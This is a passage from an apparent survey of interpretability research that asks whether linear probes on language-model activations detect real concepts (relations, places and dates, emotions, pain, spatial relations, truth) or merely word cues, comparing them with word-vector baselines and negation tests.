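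The errors also don't represent all relations equally. The largest model's precision and recall imply that in almost four fifths of its errors, the probe predicted one of the eight relations whose sentences have a median similarity of zero. These relations have the least consistent wording, so strong alignment is unlikely for them. The suspicion that the probe relies on telltale words was strongest for relations like "crosses", which produce few errors. Separate results for each relation would show whether the probe relies heavily on cues for some relations, which may not be visible in the overall averages.

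Strong alignment wouldn't prove that the probe uses a shortcut either. A good probe should rely on "crosses", which would also have a high lexical score, and the test does not separate such words from "bridge". One sentence the probe got wrong in the appendices is "Bourne's father Bob Bourne won the Stanley Cup four times as a centre". The correct relation is the position he played, but the probe predicted "sport". It may have responded to "Stanley Cup", or it may have correctly detected that he played ice hockey and selected the wrong one of two relations the sentence supports.

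These results are consistent with a probe that makes little use of cues, but also with one that relies heavily on one or two words in many sentences. The measures therefore cannot establish the authors' conclusion, though it may be right.

### When a token's credit comes from another word

TokenScore divides the credit among positions in the text, but in later layers the activation at each position also includes information from earlier words. The activation at the comma after "bridge" may include some information from "bridge", so the comma gets the credit and the lexical comparison counts this as evidence against a cue. The opposite error can also occur, because the activation at "bridge" may contain the meaning of a whole preceding phrase.

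The fill-in-the-blanks prompt makes this more likely because every word in the second copy of the sentence can carry information from any part of the first.

How much the words mix depends on the layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that tokens mix heavily and gradually become harder to identify, although they remain largely identifiable. Most of the mixing is between nearby tokens, and distant ones become relevant only in the last layers. One can calculate TokenScores for each layer separately, so one could repeat Popovič and Färber's comparison with only the early layers, where a token's score is more likely to reflect the word itself.

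Another way to measure a token's influence is to remove its contribution and see how much the result changes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets the token's value vector, which carries the information that attention heads take from it, to zero and leaves the attention pattern unchanged. In a late layer, this also removes any information the token has received from its neighbours. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead adds up the contributions of all paths from an input token to the output, through every layer. Applied to a probe's score, such a method could credit "bridge" for information that passed through the comma.

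A different kind of readout shows why this distinction matters. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) uses the activations of five tokens at a time to try to tell whether a model that is still deliberating has settled on "walk" or "drive". The readout was "walk" in only 2 of 8 cases where the five tokens included the word "walk", but in 64 of 102 cases where they did not, so it was not simply repeating a word among those tokens. But when "walk" occurred within 25 tokens and "drive" did not, the readout was "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. Looking only at the five tokens would have missed this influence of nearby words, although the numbers are small and the paper argues that nearby words cannot explain its results as a whole.

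### Checking the attributions themselves

An attribution method may highlight the words a person would expect but miss the words that influenced the model's prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review for which four results from common methods, all applied to the same model, ranked the name "Eastwood" anywhere from most to least important.

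To find out which methods work, they planted shortcuts by inserting made-up tokens into some of the training texts and letting these tokens determine the label. The trained models then scored almost 100% on new texts with planted tokens, while models trained without them scored 50%, so the first group must have relied on the tokens. On BERT, gradient times input often failed to rank these tokens at the top, with a precision of 0.29 to 0.59 depending on the data and the shortcut. A simpler method, which uses only the size of the gradient, reached 0.87 to 1.00, but on an LSTM it found only about half of the planted tokens in most tests.

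These figures do not apply to TokenScore, which starts from the heads' contributions and involves no approximation at that stage, but a similar test would be useful. One could insert a meaningless marker into the five training sentences for one relation and confirm that the probe then predicts that relation whenever the marker appears. If TokenScore did not rank the marker first, or the lexical comparison did not flag the predictions, the low figures in the table would be much less reassuring.

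Planted shortcuts have the advantage that the researcher knows what to look for. In experiments with images, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that common explanation methods were ineffective when the user did not know which misleading signal to expect. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on such a signal when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some methods more favorably, based on comparing explanations of models that do and do not rely on a misleading signal. Lexical scores help when the misleading signal is unknown because they automatically list suspicious words, but they can list only exact words from the training sentences.

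According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful if it predicts the effect of an intervention, such as hiding a token. The model must also have been prepared for that kind of intervention, because its response to a corrupted sentence may reveal little about how it handles normal ones.

TokenScore can fail this test. In the worked example, "bridge" contributes 1.2 of the total of 2.2, but deleting it might not lower the total to 1.0, because the model would then process a different sentence. Its attention weights would change, and "crosses" might contribute more or less than before.

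Researchers have run such checks on other methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) removes the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and measures the effect on the answer. It uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, like the largest one in the relation study. In reading comprehension tests, it removes words only from the passage, not the question.

Palit and colleagues tested directly how removing internal features changes a probe's score. They compared features their attributions identified as important only for a toxicity probe with features identified as important only for the model's next word. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, removing the first set lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3, while removing the second changed it by less than 1. This supports their attributions in that case. But for truthfulness in a small Llama model, removing the features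 identified as important only for the probe had almost no effect on its score.

Popovič and Färber point out that their scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation, so the word "bridge" could affect the probe's decision without affecting how the model produces the next name.

Attribution is more useful for finding things to test. In the sentence about the World Serpent, the highest scores suggest that the model focused on the serpent's other name, Jörmungandr, rather than on the last token of the name marked as the subject. Popovič and Färber think such mismatches help explain why their probe did poorly when it could use only information from the subject's last token. Similarly, a high score for "bridge" is a good reason to remove the word and see what changes.

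### Changing the words

The most direct test is to keep the trained probe unchanged and change the words in the test sentences. Popovič and Färber did not do this. For the cue word "bridge", one could use another of their 16 relations, "located in or next to body of water", and vary separately whether a sentence contains the word and whether it expresses the relation.

| Test sentence | Correct relation | Answer if the probe only looks for "bridge" |
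|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses the Tay. | crosses | crosses |
| The pipeline crosses the Tay. | crosses | next to water |
| The bridge museum stands beside the Tay. | next to water | crosses |
| The hotel stands beside the Tay. | next to water | next to water |

The second and third sentences reveal the shortcut. With many such sets, one could compare how much the margin by which "crosses" outscores the other relation changes when only the cue changes and when only the relation changes. The test should also replace the verb "crosses" with phrases such as "leads over", because a probe that detects only the verb would get all four sentences right. Replacing some unimportant words would show how much the score varies after any edit.

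*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) includes a related test of probes that identify the type of reasoning step, such as deduction or arithmetic. The test runs the unchanged probes on passages containing words typical of a different type of step. The probes still predict the correct type fairly well, so those words usually don't mislead them. But the passages may also contain words typical of the correct type, and the probes could be relying on those.

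Edited sentences can sound unnatural, so real ones would help too. Rosenman and colleagues found real sentences by looking for a classifier's suspicious predictions. For the relation probe, one could run a simple word-based classifier over Wikipedia and select sentences that mention a bridge but express another relation, and sentences that describe a crossing without mentioning a bridge.

### Using only the words

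A word-only baseline would show how well the task can be done without the language model. It would learn from the same 80 sentences as the probe, with the same names blanked out, but would receive only TF-IDF weights or static word embeddings. A stronger baseline would also count short word sequences, as researchers have done for probes that detect harmful requests.

The closest existing figures come from Bao and colleagues, who tested several classifiers on FewRel. The classifiers had five relations to choose from, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three methods, all of which represent a sentence as an average of fixed word vectors.

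| How the words are weighted | One example per relation | Five examples per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 53.2 | 72.2 |
| Rare words count more | 55.6 | 75.3 |
| Weights from a trained network | 67.1 | 83.5 |

With five examples, the relation probe scores about 90%. Simple averages of word vectors, which ignore word order, cover most of the gap between 20% and that score. With one example, all three averages score higher than the probe does on the heads' separate contributions (38 to 43%).

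The comparison is rough, though. Bao and colleagues tested ten other relations, each mostly about works of art. Entity types therefore help less than they do with the probe's 16 relations, so a word-only method might score higher on the probe's relations. But the classifiers' input included both names, while the probe's input never includes the second. The trained network also learned from 65 other relations and was given the positions of the two entities in the sentence, so the 83.5% does not come from the words alone.

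Bao and colleagues also replaced the fixed vectors with vectors from BERT, which depend on context. With five examples, the trained network's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.1% on relations but stayed at about 63% on news headlines. Bao and colleagues suggest that relations depend heavily on context, whereas keywords are mostly enough to sort headlines. But when all words were weighted equally, BERT's vectors raised accuracy on relations by less than two points.

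Even if a word-only classifier did as well as the relation probe overall, the probe might still be using something better than words. The sentences the word-only classifier gets wrong would be the most informative, as with the exceptions to the "bridge" rule. A probe that gets most of them right must be using something the classifier's word scores do not capture.

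## Places, dates and emotions decoded from fixed word vectors

The relation probe still lacks a word-only baseline, but Barenholtz has run one on some of the best-known results in probing, which concern where places are and when people lived. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) first reported these results in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or also something like a map and a timeline, and found evidence for the map and timeline.

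They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through Llama-2 models, usually with no other text, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Linear probes then predicted a latitude and longitude, or a date, from this activation. The table shows *R²* on names the probes were not trained on.

| What the probe predicts | Names | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
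| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and adding a question about the location or date to the prompt made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model, though not a complete one.

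About a quarter of the worldwide place names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", which indicates where the place is. Gurnee and Tegmark moved the state or province to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at the word "Iowa". But the activation at "County" can still carry information from "Iowa".

### The same probes without a language model

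Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the worldwide-places and historical-figures experiments with static embeddings, keeping the same names, train-test split and type of probe. For "Caspian Sea", the probe's input was the average of the fixed vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea". Barenholtz tried three widely used sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and also probed Llama-2-7b and a smaller open model, Pythia-2.8B.

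| Input to the probe | *R²*, coordinates | *R²*, year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The word vectors reach more than half of Llama-2's score on both tasks, although each set lacks vectors for some names, which Barenholtz left out. Llama-2 is clearly better, and only part of the improvement comes from combining the pieces of names that its tokenizer has split. Averaging the vectors from Llama-2's own input table over all of a name's tokens gives only about 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, so the rest of the improvement comes from the model's layers.

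To see what a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to those of place names in one part of the world than in another. Names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names further west to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, and names further south to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". For some words, this similarity correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Barenholtz picked the most extreme words out of almost 16,000, so the list illustrates the signal without testing it.

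### How word counts can contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this works. Static embeddings come from counts of which words occur near each other. For words *i* and *j*, the quantity that matters is roughly

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where *P<sub>ij</sub>* is how often the two words occur together and *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>* is how often they would do so by chance. Training produces vectors whose dot products approximate these values.

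If *M<sub>ij</sub>* depends only on the distance between places *i* and *j*, and decreases as that distance grows, then the dot products encode all the distances between the places. Those distances determine a map, except for its orientation. Karkada and colleagues found that real text comes close to meeting this condition for months, historical years and American states.

For evenly spaced items, they proved that the vectors consist of waves. The two largest components for month *m* are proportional to

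$$\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12} \quad \text{and} \quad \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}$$

which puts the twelve months in a circle. Smaller components contain faster waves. A linear probe can recover a coordinate by adding waves together, in the same way that a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and each extra wave makes the result more precise.

The circle of months still appeared when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two months from the statistics, because words like "ski" occur more often near "December" than near "August". They also found the predicted shapes in the activations of large language models, but their proofs apply only to word vectors, and language models adapt to context. For example, if a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular as the activations pass through the layers.

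If the statistics of text contain a rough map, a model could acquire one by learning those statistics, so it is harder to treat learning superficial statistics and learning a map as alternatives.

### Countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out another problem with their results. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country and no information about where the countries are. A linear probe could still compute

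$$\text{latitude} = \sum_c (\text{average latitude of country } c) \times (1 \text{ if the place is in } c, \text{ otherwise } 0)$$

If the model encoded only which country each place is in, the probe would learn where the countries are from its training labels. It would then put Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France.

Barenholtz calculated how well such a probe could do by predicting each place's position as the average position of the training places in its true country. These predictions have an *R²* of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's 0.88 for each. For historical figures, predicting the average for the correct century gives an *R²* of 1.00 after rounding. Countries are small compared to the world, and a century is short compared to the nearly 2,800 years in the data, so getting the order within a country or century wrong barely lowers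 *R²*.

Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage over word vectors lies mostly in choosing the right country or century. But this measure was almost bound to give that result, because countries and centuries account for nearly all the variation.

A more direct test subtracts each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates what is left. A predictor that uses only group membership scores zero on this test.

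| Input to the probe | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

These correlations are low, but a blurred timeline would also produce low ones. Suppose the probe reads a continuous timeline with random errors that are equally large in every period. The expected correlation within centuries is then about

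$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma^2(1-R^2)/R^2}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of all the years of death and *σ<sub>w</sub>* is the standard deviation within a century. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, and Barenholtz's figures imply about 450 years for the whole dataset. With Llama-2's *R²* of 0.78, the formula gives 0.12, exactly what Llama-2 scored. It gives 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, which are also very close. The weak ordering within centuries therefore can't tell us whether the models have a blurred timeline or just sort people into periods.

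For places, the same calculation supports Barenholtz. If a map had Llama-2's *R²* and its errors were spread evenly, the correlations within countries should be about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The actual correlations are 0.35 and 0.23, so the probe sorts places into countries better than it orders them within each country.

However, the activations contain more detail than this probe uses. Barenholtz removed the part of them that a linear model could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its *R²* was close to zero, as expected, but within countries it reached correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe may not use this detail because getting the country right improves its overall score much more. After Barenholtz also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict within countries, the correlations were still 0.46 and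 0.39. So Llama-2 has some information about where places are within countries that a linear rule cannot get from the averaged word vectors.

### Places and periods missing from the training data

If a model has a map, a probe might be able to place a country that was left out of the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the model could instead have features for larger regions that include the missing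 country.

When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, every probe failed. Llama-2's *R²* was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The word vectors did even worse, with scores down to −0.94. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's typical error was about 150 degrees of longitude.

This is a hard test for the probe as well as the model. Without the Americas, hardly any training places are far to the west, so the probe can't easily learn which activations correspond to western longitudes. A model with a good internal map could still fail, because the probe has to learn how to convert that map into degrees.

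Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods by year of death and left out one period at a time. Llama-2's *R²* was 0.19 and Pythia's was 0.11, while GloVe and Word2Vec scored below zero. These scores are low, but the difference suggests that the language models' activations order the periods somewhat better than the averaged word vectors do.

### Vectors for particular places and people

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish between places or people that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to the article and on the other articles it is linked with. Like the BERT variant that Poerner and colleagues built, this method replaces the words in a name with a vector for the specific place or person.

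Such vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. The table compares all methods only on those items. Half of the predictions have an error below the median error.

| Input to the probe | *R²*, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | *R²*, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
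| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

By *R²*, the entity vectors do about as well as Pythia on places and almost as well as Llama-2 on years of death. But their median error on places is 2,448 km, which is twice Pythia's and much larger than Llama-2's 758 km. *R²* squares the errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many good ones.

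The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage over language models. Each vector is already matched to the correct place or person, whereas a language model has to work out the identity from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place data. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the identity is known, not as a fair comparison with language models.

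The entity vectors don't show that Llama-2 relies on word cues. An averaged word vector can contain a cue from a name, such as "Iowa", much as a probe can use "bridge" in a sentence. But the vector for a particular town contains information that the town's name may not reveal. If Llama-2 retrieves similar information when given the name, it has stored knowledge about the town, even if that knowledge consists of associations with other words.

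### What the baseline can and cannot rule out

For Gurnee and Tegmark's argument to hold, Llama-2 must score higher than a system with only word associations could. Barenholtz shows that such a system can achieve a large part of Llama-2's score, so successful decoding does not by itself establish that Llama-2 has a model of the world.

The word-vector results don't show that Llama-2 lacks an internal map. If it had a good one, a probe could still predict coordinates from its activations, and the word vectors would score just as well as they do now. Barenholtz explicitly does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. Llama-2's advantage over the word-vector baseline could come from richer associations or from something different in kind, and Barenholtz says the comparisons cannot fully separate these.

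More informative tests would use items whose usual word associations conflict with the facts, as Barenholtz suggests. For example, a probe that relies on the usual associations of "Paris" should place Paris, Texas, too close to France. Changing the model's activations provides another type of evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track location or date, and fixing the value of one of them changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared.

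Testing newer models would also help. The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Larger models may have more detailed maps or do better with missing continents.

### Emotions without the emotion words

Researchers who probe for emotions often try to prevent word cues by keeping the emotion's name out of the text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text.

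Banning the name of an emotion from a story does not remove the words that tend to accompany that emotion. In one story about desperation, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The word "desperate" never appears, but the story contains many words that often appear near it in other texts.

Barenholtz tested how much these words reveal. The original stories are not public, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a different model. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other 11 with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics that were not in the training data. Their accuracy in identifying the correct emotion out of 12 was 41 to 51%, compared with about 8% for uniform guessing. Even the vector for the emotion's name, with no training on stories, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

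The same thing happened with Reddit comments, which were written without a ban. Barenholtz removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained the name of an emotion, a synonym or a related form. The average AUC over 27 emotions fell by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

Sofroniew and colleagues use a better control in another experiment. A user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the dose changes, from safe to dangerous. The model's activations along the emotion directions changed with the dose. Words that often appear near "afraid" can't explain this, because the rest of the sentence is the same at every dose. A probe might still respond to large numbers in general, so the evidence is strongest if larger numbers are bad news in some sentences and good news in others.

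### Pain and its usual vocabulary

Probes for pain raise the same issue. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, asked a model with 9 billion parameters to choose a number for points. Some prompts included a threat of pain for one choice, and others included a promise of pleasure. A probe perfectly separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts, starting in the first layers. But the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", so a rule that looks for "pain" would also separate them perfectly. They report that a baseline using only word counts retained much of the signal.

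Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used more carefully chosen sentences. Some describe painful situations, such as a knife slicing into a finger, and others describe situations that resemble them in one respect, such as footsteps coming closer. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction for pain. In 25 models, this direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on new sentences from the main set.

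An independent review of the study found that keyword methods reached at most 0.73 on the same sentences and concluded that the models' success was not due to wording. But averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 in Barenholtz's test. The main set has only 200 short sentences, so a telltale word in one may never appear in another. Keyword counts also treat "knife" and "blade" as unrelated, even though their vectors are similar. A baseline that only counts words can therefore make a probe seem much less dependent on vocabulary than it is.

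The language models did better on other tests. The pain directions in every model separated pain from intense positive experiences, but the word vectors did so only weakly (AUC 0.66 to 0.71).

In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues tested static word vectors and got almost the same AUC as Barenholtz, 0.84 to 0.88. They argue that other properties of the pain direction are more important. One is that it responds more strongly when a user mistreats the model than when a user describes their own suffering. That gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations in the language models, but between −0.44 and 0.30 in the word vectors.

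Tagliabue and colleagues also changed who an insult was aimed at while keeping most of the words, for example from "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The response along the pain direction fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. Vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain this. But as they note, a user who insults themselves may also come across as suffering, which itself lowers the response. The result is evidence that the models distinguish who is being insulted, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents anything like pain in the model itself.

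### When the sentence contains the relation

When a probe predicts the relation between two objects, the word cue can be the name of that relation. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal model of three-dimensional space in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They combined 61 household objects with six relations in the template "The [object] is [relation] the [object]", as in "The cup is above the table". A linear probe then predicted the relation from the activation at the end of the sentence.

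The probe that Tehenan and colleagues trained was 100% accurate at all three layers they report. But every sentence states the relation, so a rule that looks for words such as "above" and "behind" would also get 100%. They used different objects in the training and test sentences, which prevents the probe from memorising pairs of objects, but the same six relation phrases appear in both. They report no word-only baseline. The result shows that information about the relation phrase reaches the end of the sentence, which could happen without any representation of space.

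They offer the arrangement of the relations as further evidence. In three-dimensional space, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and so should "in front of" and "behind". Both pairs were roughly opposite after they reduced the activations to three dimensions, but in the full activation space, the directions for "in front of" and "behind" were nearly at right angles.

Tehenan and colleagues also found that the average activation for "diagonally above and to the right" was close to the sum of the averages for "above" and "right", again after reducing the number of dimensions. A spatial model could explain this, but so could the wording, because the longer phrase contains both "above" and "right". If each word adds its own vector, the result will be close to the sum.

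The objects' own activations also clustered by position, but it is unclear what this means. In the template, the first object comes before the relation, so its activation cannot contain information about it. The clusters presumably come from prompts that mention the object again.

Tehenan and colleagues ran causal experiments to test whether the directions influence the model's answers, which a probe cannot show. They added the direction for a relation to the model's activations and asked the model where the object was. The model named the intended relation in 446 of 600 cases (74.3%). The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front of" and 5% for "behind". The directions can therefore influence the answers, at least for most of the relations.

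This still doesn't show that the directions change a spatial model, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the intended word. Adding the direction for "above" may just make the model more likely to produce the word "above". It would be better to ask the model whether the cup would land on the table if it fell, since it would have to use the cup's position to answer rather than just name the relation.

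## Probes for true and false statements

The word "above" indicates the spatial relation in "The cup is above the table", but nothing in the wording of "Tripoli is a city in Libya" shows that it is true. A probe that separates true statements from false ones therefore seems to depend on the model's internal knowledge.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell presented evidence that a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They collected about 6,000 statements on six topics, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), their probe was a small network with three hidden layers that took the activations of two models with about 7 billion parameters as input. They trained it on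 five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71 to 83%, depending on the model.

Leaving a topic out of the training data works much like a lexical split. The probe cannot succeed by memorising which animals live in water, but it can still use anything that correlates with truth in all six topics.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and then added negations, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers.

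| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Six other topics | 81–83 |
| Negated scientific facts | Six other topics | 37–41 |
| Negated scientific facts | All seven topics and negated company statements | 53–60 |
| Companies | Six other topics | 72–77 |
| Negated company statements | Six other topics | 43–56 |
| Negated company statements | All seven topics and negated scientific facts | 57–63 |

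A probe that ignored negation would get a negated statement right only when it got the original wrong. Its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%, so these probes did respond to negation, but they were still less accurate than random guessing.

The third row shows a more serious failure. The probes' training data included the scientific facts, correctly labeled, and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than chance on the same facts with "not" added.

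Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes learned a property that matches truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Many properties could fit, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" or "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt it can rule out all of them. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and most of those are commonly believed.

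They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements, *x*<sup>+</sup> and its negation *x*<sup>−</sup>, and looks for a probe *p* that minimises

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. But a probe that gives 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one satisfies both. Levinstein and Herrmann first adjusted the activations in a way that should have hidden the negation, but their probes still found almost exactly this solution. At the last layer, the probes gave an average of 0.968 to the statements without a negation and 0.035 to the negated ones, and their accuracy was 55%.

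### Truth or close association

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the problem with simpler statements and three Llama 2 models. Most of their statements follow a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]". When they reduced the activations of the two larger models to two dimensions, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the smallest model, statements comparing numbers grouped by wording instead, such as whether they contained "eighty".

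If every city and every country is equally common in true and false statements, a linear rule that scores each word separately cannot tell the true statements from the false ones. The two names have to be combined, but the model may combine them into a signal simpler than truth, such as whether "Beijing" and "China" often occur together. Marks and Tegmark call this "close association".

A little algebra shows why negation matters here. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be 1 if the city and the country are closely associated and −1 if they are not. In plain statements, *c* = *t*. In negated ones, *c* = −*t*, because "Beijing is not in China" is false. A probe that adds up both signals has the score

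$$a\,t + b\,c = \begin{cases}(a+b)\,t & \text{plain statements}\\ (a-b)\,t & \text{negated statements}\end{cases}$$

Training on plain statements determines only whether *a* + *b* is large. If *b* is larger than *a*, the probe will be right about plain statements and consistently wrong about negated ones. If the training data includes both kinds, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on *t*, if the model encodes it. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data, the probes did better on other datasets, mainly on negated translations.

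They also tested whether their probes were just detecting probable text. In the largest model, the truth of city statements correlates with the probability the model gives them at 0.85, but for negated city statements the correlation is −0.63. They trained another probe to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. This probe did well on some of the true/false datasets but worse than chance on others, particularly those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The probes trained on true and false statements did better overall, so they must use more than probability.

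For the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. This result is weaker than it looks, because truth and probability are most closely linked in the translations, with a correlation of 0.95. A probe that partly relied on probability could therefore also score well.

### Larger models and deeper layers

The debate that these 2023 results started has since changed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the failures on negation were due more to the models than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version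 of Llama 3.1 70B.

Success here means only an AUC above 0.5, so a nearly useless probe with an AUC of 0.55 would count. On one topic, the probes had an AUC of 1.0 with the trained Llama model and 0.50 to 0.58 with a randomly initialised one, so their performance depended on what the model had learned in training. But this control cannot show whether the probes detected truth or word association, because a random network has not learned that "Beijing" goes with "China" either.

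The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to zero, so they nearly always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

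To explain this, they used a distinction from *Truth is Universal* (2024) between two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. A second direction also separates them, but its sign flips in negated statements, like *c* in the formula above. At layer 7, the general direction accounted for about 10% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 38%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the second.

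Bao, Zhang and colleagues probed this model at layer 12 or 13, where the two directions are about equally strong. Some of the failures they attribute to less capable models might therefore disappear if they probed a few layers later.

Poulis and colleagues also report a result that word cues can hardly explain. They trained a probe only on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", half of them wrong, and tested it at layer 25 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities. The average AUC over the three was 0.96. Since no AUC can exceed 1, the AUC for negated statements must have been at least about 0.88. The equations contain no city names, and a probe that had only learned to recognise likely text should have got the negated statements wrong. Arithmetic and geography seem to have some signal for correctness in common.

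That signal has clear limits:

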